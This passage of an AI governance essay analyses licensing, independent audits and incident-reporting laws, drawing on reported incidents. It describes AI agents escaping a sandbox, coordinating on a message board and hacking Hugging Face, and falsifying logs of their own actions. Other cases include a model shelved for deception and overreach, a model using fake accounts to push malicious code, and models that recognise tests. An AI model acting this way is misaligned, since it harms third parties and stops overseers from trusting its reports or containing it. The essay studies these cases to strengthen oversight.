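A licensing regulator needs a standard on which to base its decisions. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that prescribes a particular test. A company knows exactly how to satisfy a rule, but the rule may be out of date within a year and may encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as understanding improves.

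If the regulator approves the run, it can attach conditions. It might require the company to test the model only in isolation, to keep its monitoring switched on and to ask before lowering any safeguard. A release licence might limit the model to a few hundred customers at first. Inspectors then check that the company complies, and the company has to repeat its risk assessment if the model turns out to be more capable than the company thought.

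The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence if the company breaks the conditions, as financial regulators can with banks. A company that has spent $1 billion on an approved run will argue that it has a right to finish the run. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to define exactly what a licence entitles the developer to and when that entitlement begins, because the American Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking it away.

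### Drugs, aircraft and germs

A drug company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, and in the United States it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving it to people. It then tries the drug on progressively larger groups. The FDA reviews the results before the drug goes on sale and keeps watching for side effects afterwards.

The gradual exposure used in drug trials would suit AI models well. A developer could try a model in isolation, then among its staff, then with a few customers, and need permission for each step. The trials themselves are a poor guide to testing AI, because they measure what a fixed compound does to patients with a particular disease, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Unlike a compound, a model might also recognise that it is in a trial, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that it might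 deceive the people evaluating it.

The FAA approves the design of an aircraft in a type certificate, and a separate production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind for frontier AI. Copying is simpler for models than for aircraft because every copy is identical and needs no separate inspection. But a model's behaviour depends on the tools, instructions and accounts that its deployer gives it, so a regulator that approved the model alone would not know how it would be used. Developers also change their models far more often than manufacturers change aircraft designs, so the law would have to specify how large an update needs a new approval.

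Anderljung and colleagues mention two other precedents, which fit a training licence better. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and flies under restrictions, even though its builders are only doing research. Most American laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, assess security risks and accept inspections. A laboratory that keeps anthrax has to show that the anthrax will stay inside, but doesn't have to prove that it is harmless.

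### From the 2023 proposal to the bills of 2026

Licensing had prominent early supporters. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing system, and Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, asked for "a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing and incident reporting. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey from April 2023 in which 70% of Americans supported government approval before certain AI systems are released.

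Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a later, milder bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme and, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, to disclose material such as code and training data. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as hiding true capabilities, among the dangers the programme would study.

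The bill would make testing compulsory but sets no score that a model has to reach. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

By September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a stronger power, to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A power to block is weaker than a licence if the developer may go ahead unless officials object, because officials then have to find the problem in time.

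The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026, goes furthest. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as, in effect, a permit system for work on advanced AI. The department could change the threshold for "advanced" as the technology developed and would have complete access to developers' computers and buildings. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

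In addition to requiring licences, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* permanently bans two kinds of system, with no permit available for either. The first is any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that models already in use have the forbidden traits. The objection has force because today's best models match people at many intellectual tasks, and a court that read the first definition literally might find that the ban covered most of the models the department was supposed to license. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the ban to the second definition, but that would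 be much harder to test for.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all said that they would stop or pause if their models advanced faster than their safeguards. When the sponsors unveiled it, Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority and take over in January 2027, but Wilkins notes that it is not yet clear whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so the sponsors of both acts will probably have to reintroduce them.

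### No agreed test for control

A regulator cannot sensibly license something that nobody knows how to test. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating controllability "remains an open area of research". A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty.

To be 95% confident that an agent will break out of its limits less than once in a million tasks, the regulator needs to see it complete about three million test tasks without a breakout, according to a statistical rule of thumb. Computers can run that many tests, but an agent that performs ten million tasks a day could then still break out almost ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both. In the Hugging Face case, the agents traded advice on a message board, which a regulator who tested one agent at a time would have missed.

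Supporters of licensing can argue that a regulator should refuse a licence when it cannot tell whether a model is safe. But if no developer can meet the standard, licensing becomes a ban, and a regulator under pressure to approve something may accept weak evidence instead. The public would then trust a model because it is licensed, even though the licence is poor evidence of safety.

The rules for dangerous germs suggest that it would be better to license the containment measures. Inspectors can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether anyone reads the alerts and whether staff can stop every agent at once. Mark and Scher draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where a company needs separate permissions to build and run a reactor and must include features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest cutting systems off from outside networks and preventing anyone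 from copying a model out.

This works for training and internal tests, but much less well for release. Customers want an agent that can use their accounts and reach the internet, which a contained agent cannot do. The regulator would still have to judge how a released model behaves, and rely on gradual exposure and a quick way to withdraw it.

### Expertise and capture

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They believe regulators are still better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules, which is another reason they prefer to start with principles. They also urge governments to hire quickly.

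The Hugging Face case suggests that this will be difficult. OpenAI's own responders did not understand what the agents were doing on the message board, and an official in Washington reading their report would probably not have understood more. But a licence could still require a company to pause any test it cannot explain, because the official would only need to be told that nobody understands the test.

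Mark and Scher concede that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, and by then developers may have replaced the models it was written for.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without corruption, because an agency that knows less than a company has to rely on the company's experts. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how a new flight-control system worked, and the system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The risk is serious for AI, where the gap in knowledge is wider. Aircraft certification is still worthwhile, and the authorities were able to ground the 737 MAX worldwide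 within days of the second crash.

An expensive application can also benefit established companies. A $20 million application would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. A company in OpenAI's position has a reason to favour a licence that smaller rivals cannot afford, whatever its other motives. Anderljung and colleagues would subsidise smaller applicants. To prevent regulatory capture more generally, they suggest consulting many interest groups, rotating officials between jobs and making former regulators wait before they work for the industry. A high threshold for requiring a licence also helps, because a company that cannot afford the application is unlikely to be training a frontier model.

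### Free speech

American courts distrust any law that makes people get permission before they speak, which lawyers call a prior restraint. If publishing a model counts as speech, a law that requires a licence to release one may be a prior restraint.

Courts have not settled whether publishing an AI model counts as protected speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated its source code as speech because researchers read and discuss it, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, resemble object code, since nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which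 engineers read, and the text that people produce with a model.

Even a licence that restricts speech can be lawful if its standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a court can review it, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with the main attraction of licensing, which is that the developer has to prove its model safe. An agency could still demand evidence from applicants, but it would need its own evidence to defend a refusal in court.

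The safeguards are unnecessary if the law is neutral about what people say and regulates only when, where or how they say it. The government then has to show that the law is substantially related to an important interest. If the law singles out a subject, the government has to meet a much harder test by showing that its interest is compelling and the law is narrowly drawn. A rule about whether an agent breaks into servers looks neutral because it concerns conduct, but a rule about whether a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen probably singles out a subject.

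Control failures therefore have the easier legal test, but Mark and Scher worry that some judges will find loss of control too abstract to justify any restriction. They expect more success with biological weapons, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even legal training, without requiring proof that an attack was close. They were writing in 2025, and a government lawyer could now cite what happened to Hugging Face as a concrete example of loss of control.

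A training licence should face less resistance than a release licence, because a company that trains a model on its own servers has not yet published anything. Either kind needs a new statute, because the Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on such an important power. A president therefore could not create the system by executive order.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

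On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models a week earlier, until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

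OpenAI had thus applied a voluntary version of both licences within about a week. Its internal rules also contain something like a trigger, because they require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that an earlier Astra model had reached this level.

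The decision weakens the claim that testing for control is useless. OpenAI found enough wrong with a valuable product during testing to stop its release, and a regulator with the same results could have refused a licence. But the tests caught visible deception, and a model that deceived more skilfully might have passed.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI would do the same again. The company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. It made the announcement two months after taking responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A licence requirement would also apply when there was no public scrutiny, and to rivals that would otherwise gain from OpenAI's restraint. However, it might make the evidence worse. Unless somebody else runs the tests, a company that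 needs a regulator's approval has more reason to avoid looking closely for deception than one that alone decides what to do with its results.

### Which failures a licence could have prevented

A release licence would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Such a licence might even make similar accidents more likely, because developers would have to test their models' capabilities before applying, and the attack began during a capability test.

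A training licence could have prevented the break-in if its conditions had still applied while the company tested the model after training. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, so a condition suspending testing after any such escape would have stopped the work more than a month before the break-in. A vaguer condition, such as a duty to respond appropriately, would probably have failed, because the staff on call after the alert of 27 June thought that continuing was appropriate. An inspection beforehand might also have failed, because an inspector could easily have approved the flawed software through which the agents got out.

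Neither licence would have done much to protect Binance. If the thieves fed deceptive text to the exchange's AI tool, a release licence for the underlying model might have required better, though not complete, resistance to prompt injection. If they took over an employee's account, even a model that met every condition of its licence would have followed their instructions. The useful precaution was to limit what the tool could access. Binance decided how much access to give it, but the licensing proposals are aimed at companies that develop frontier models.

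## Independent audits

In an independent audit, outside experts examine a company's models, records and staff and report whether its safety claims are accurate. A company can agree to an audit without needing a regulator or a licence.

Supporters of independent audits argue that auditors work faster than a government and are more credible than the company being audited. The Hugging Face case supports both claims. California complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, started work at its offices that evening and published their report four weeks later. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, did not include the number of agents that took part in the attack. The auditors counted about 700, and OpenAI confirmed the figure, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700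 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for independent audits, pointing out that AI systems get less outside scrutiny than company accounts or consumer products. Publishing more information would not solve this, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors handle the same problem by reading the confidential records and publishing only their conclusions.

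Preparing transcripts for an outside auditor can uncover incidents that a developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

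### What auditors examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level means that the auditor was in a good position to find out whether the company is safe, not that it is.

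- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reports on one system. This is the best that anyone does today.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and assesses the company as a whole.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted.
- At level 4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important.

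Suppose a company claims that agents in its test environment cannot reach the internet. A level 1 auditor might read the design documents and try to reach the internet from inside the environment. A level 2 auditor might also review the network logs and incident records and interview the engineers. A level 4 auditor would have to be sure that nobody had edited the logs or concealed a second environment. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

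Auditors' access should match the level of the audit. They may need to see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and allocates computing power, and the company's records of its safety decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Someone testing a model gives it tasks and records what it does, whereas someone auditing an organisation also checks who reads the results and what they do about them. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release would have revealed nothing about the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But an auditor examining OpenAI's test environment could have noticed that agents installed software through a shared service that was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. That service became the message board. A drill might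 also have shown that the staff on call would let a test continue without understanding the alert.

METR tried something close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, including models the public could not buy.

The distinction applies to deployers too. Someone could have tested the model behind Binance's AI tool for prompt injection without learning how much the tool had permission to access. Accountants already sell examinations of how a company protects its customers' data, and the American accountants' association has begun to offer one with quarterly tests of the company's AI agents. Quarterly tests would have been too slow to catch the thieves, who emptied the wallets nine days after using the tool. But the tests might well have revealed the tool's permissions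 if the auditor had examined access as well as the model.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside checks. Developers can follow its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

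Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still evaluate its models under the Act and persuade the European Commission that its own method is adequate. The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules give Europe a fairly strong basis for outside testing of models, but a much weaker one for auditing whole companies.

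A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how far they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to hire any. Developers that make a false statement about catastrophic risk may face a penalty of up to $1 million. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The federal government has a promise. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It has four layers: internal controls, a team that monitors them, outside audits and oversight by the board. The companies set dates only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

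| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house group to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

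Each company will write its own standards, which the auditors are supposed to check, but the auditors will start work a month before those standards are due. They also have no deadline for finishing.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. A signatory that misses a deadline therefore breaks no law, though the administration could embarrass the company or press for a statute. A company that announced an audit it had not commissioned would face greater legal risk, because the FTC or a state could call the announcement deceptive, much as California says OpenAI's statements about secure testing are deceptive.

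The accord also leaves open who may call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not say what qualifications auditors need, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A signatory could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these points, and the six companies could easily add them.

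### Six days at OpenAI

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the Hugging Face attack in three visits totalling six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They questioned nine of the company's researchers.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This check is one of the most valuable parts of the investigation, because a company that chooses the evidence can mislead an auditor without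 lying.

Greenblatt and the others counted the agents and established their motives. They also found that agents had learned to falsify the records of their own actions. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run in secret. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such a falsification. All were small experiments, apparently meant to deceive the benchmark's scorer, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones. This is worrying for anyone who audits AI agents by reading their logs.

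They also described the agents' instructions in general terms. The agents were supposed to attack each target only through a specified flaw and were warned that they would fail if they used another method. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May message boards and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's handling of the incident and its planned repairs were all out of scope. The investigators therefore could not address whether OpenAI took reasonable care, the most important question in a negligence suit.

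The auditors also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer access either, so they could not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act in such mild terms that its summary was misleading. The investigators did not catch the agents in any outright lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

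### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. It supports this with four separate claims. The models probably have no strong hidden capabilities. The misbehaviour Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely. If some misalignment exists anyway, safeguards would probably prevent much of the damage.

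In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. They had far less access than the team at OpenAI, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They ran no tests and could not check the report's facts independently. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

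The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

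An independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic, but reporting only that would leave out most of this. A conclusion that a model is safe is more likely to last if it rests on working safeguards than if it rests on the model's limited capabilities, because the next model may be more capable. Timing was again a problem when METR reviewed another part of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

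Brundage and colleagues would have every audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. If an audit's conclusion relies on models having weak capabilities, the auditor could name a test score in advance. Once any model exceeded that score, including one used only inside the company, nobody could cite the audit as evidence of safety.

Cotra (2026), who took part in the OpenAI investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is aligned, but a much weaker one to inspecting the model's containment. Such an inspection would have been more useful in the Hugging Face case.

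### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. If an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing an audit at each of five firms that judge independently, a company that can quietly try them one after another has an 83% chance of getting a pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standardising the terms on which companies engage auditors, so that companies cannot shop around. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

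METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment for these assessments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that some of those employees also use. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators working inside a laboratory to the supervisors whom governments place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

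METR's verdicts on Anthropic seem independent. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Auditors' dependence on companies' goodwill is a more serious concern. The investigators at OpenAI wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor whom the company had to admit by law would not have to weigh that risk.

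Access has improved since the August risk report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team. It adds that Anthropic gave them hardware and a place to work, and has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, which is better than publishing nothing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

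To weaken their financial tie to auditors, developers could pay into a common fund that an outside body would use to hire auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want the auditors themselves to be audited. Their model is the board that the United States set up in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. An AI version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

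### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model detects 80% of an auditor's tests and always follows the rules in those, but breaks them in 10% of the rest. The auditor will see it break the rules in 2% of all tests. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will break the rules in 10% of real tasks, five times the rate the auditor saw.

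Auditors already disagree over results because models may recognise when they are being tested. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. Anthropic's August risk report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

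Mistaking a real environment for a simulation is also dangerous, because a model may then do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In the four break-ins Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real work. They can try to suppress the internal signals that seem to accompany recognising a test, and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They can also examine what the model has done in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This requires access to company logs, which level 1 audits often lack.

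### Auditor liability and AI-written work

Another remedy is to make auditors liable for carelessness. American courts have long been reluctant to do this for financial audits. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender lost its money after relying on the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, which accountants had approved. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for mere negligence, because an unlimited number of people might rely on the same accounts. Many courts have since allowed claims by people the auditor knew would use its report.

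Even the wider rule would not help Hugging Face, which never relied on an audit of OpenAI. A legislature could instead make auditors pay part of the damages when a safeguard they carelessly approved fails and the failure injures an outsider. This liability would give auditors a reason to insist on better access, but also a reason to write vague reports or refuse the riskiest clients, and few other qualified AI auditors could take those clients on. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the law protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice.

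Auditors should also check whether a company's staff understand the work that AI does for them. Anthropic's risk report lists code review among the measures that can block harm, but reviewing AI-written code offers no protection if the engineer approves a change without understanding it. An auditor could select approved changes at random and ask the engineers to explain, without help from an AI, what each one does and how it could fail. If engineers had misunderstood one change in twenty, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one misunderstood change. The auditor could also, with management's consent, plant harmless faults in proposed changes and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor should take the largest sample from code that controls monitoring or isolates a test, because a misunderstanding there could disable the safeguards on which the rest of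 the audit relies.

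## Mandatory incident reporting

METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already admitted to it. A mandatory reporting law requires a company to tell a government office about a serious failure by a deadline, whether or not the company would choose to admit it.

Supporters argue that governments should find out what is going wrong before they choose stronger instruments. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects records of real failures to show evaluators what to test for, insurers which precautions reduce losses, and courts which failures a company could have foreseen. People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on reporting, because recording that an agent broke into a server doesn't require estimating that chance. Reporting also burdens companies less than licensing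 does. It doesn't delay releases, and a company that has investigated its own accident has already done most of what a report requires.

One company's report can also help others find similar failures. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. All these disclosures were voluntary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a think-tank policy brief, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and companies that chose to disclose them, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

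### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. There are four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
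- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

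The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must give the incident's date, describe it in a "short and plain statement", explain why the law covers it and disclose whether it arose from internal use. The developer may send further information later but doesn't have to.

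Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, but from 2027 Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary every year. The public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the law requires the office to review only the developers' reports. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them.

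### Why the Hugging Face attack did not qualify

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

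The deception category is harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's benchmark was designed to measure how well models attack software. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had falsified records of their actions and that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. Snow testified more than two weeks before those findings came out.

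OpenAI could still answer that the agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, and that small falsifications do not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects that no developer can confidently judge whether the risk is materially higher. A company that is unsure can therefore convince itself that it has nothing to report.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

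The Binance theft easily exceeds the $1 billion threshold, and SB 53 counts intangible property. But people directed the theft, so it is hard to argue that the AI tool acted without human oversight. If the thieves used deceptive text to turn the tool against Binance's engineers, the tool might have "evaded the control of its user", and the developer of the underlying model might have had to report the incident. Binance would have no duty under SB 53 unless it had trained a frontier model.

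### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) explain that these laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but define a reportable incident in essentially the same way. They found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition, so the shorter deadline will apply to events that rarely happen.

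The shorter deadline would be useful if the definition were better. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the second week of July. If the deadline had been counted from the alert, a report would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour rule, but not until 12 July under a 15-day one.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that the RAISE Act also creates a state agency to monitor incidents and enforce the law. But they warn that the reports may be unreliable, because there are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents.

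### The European duty

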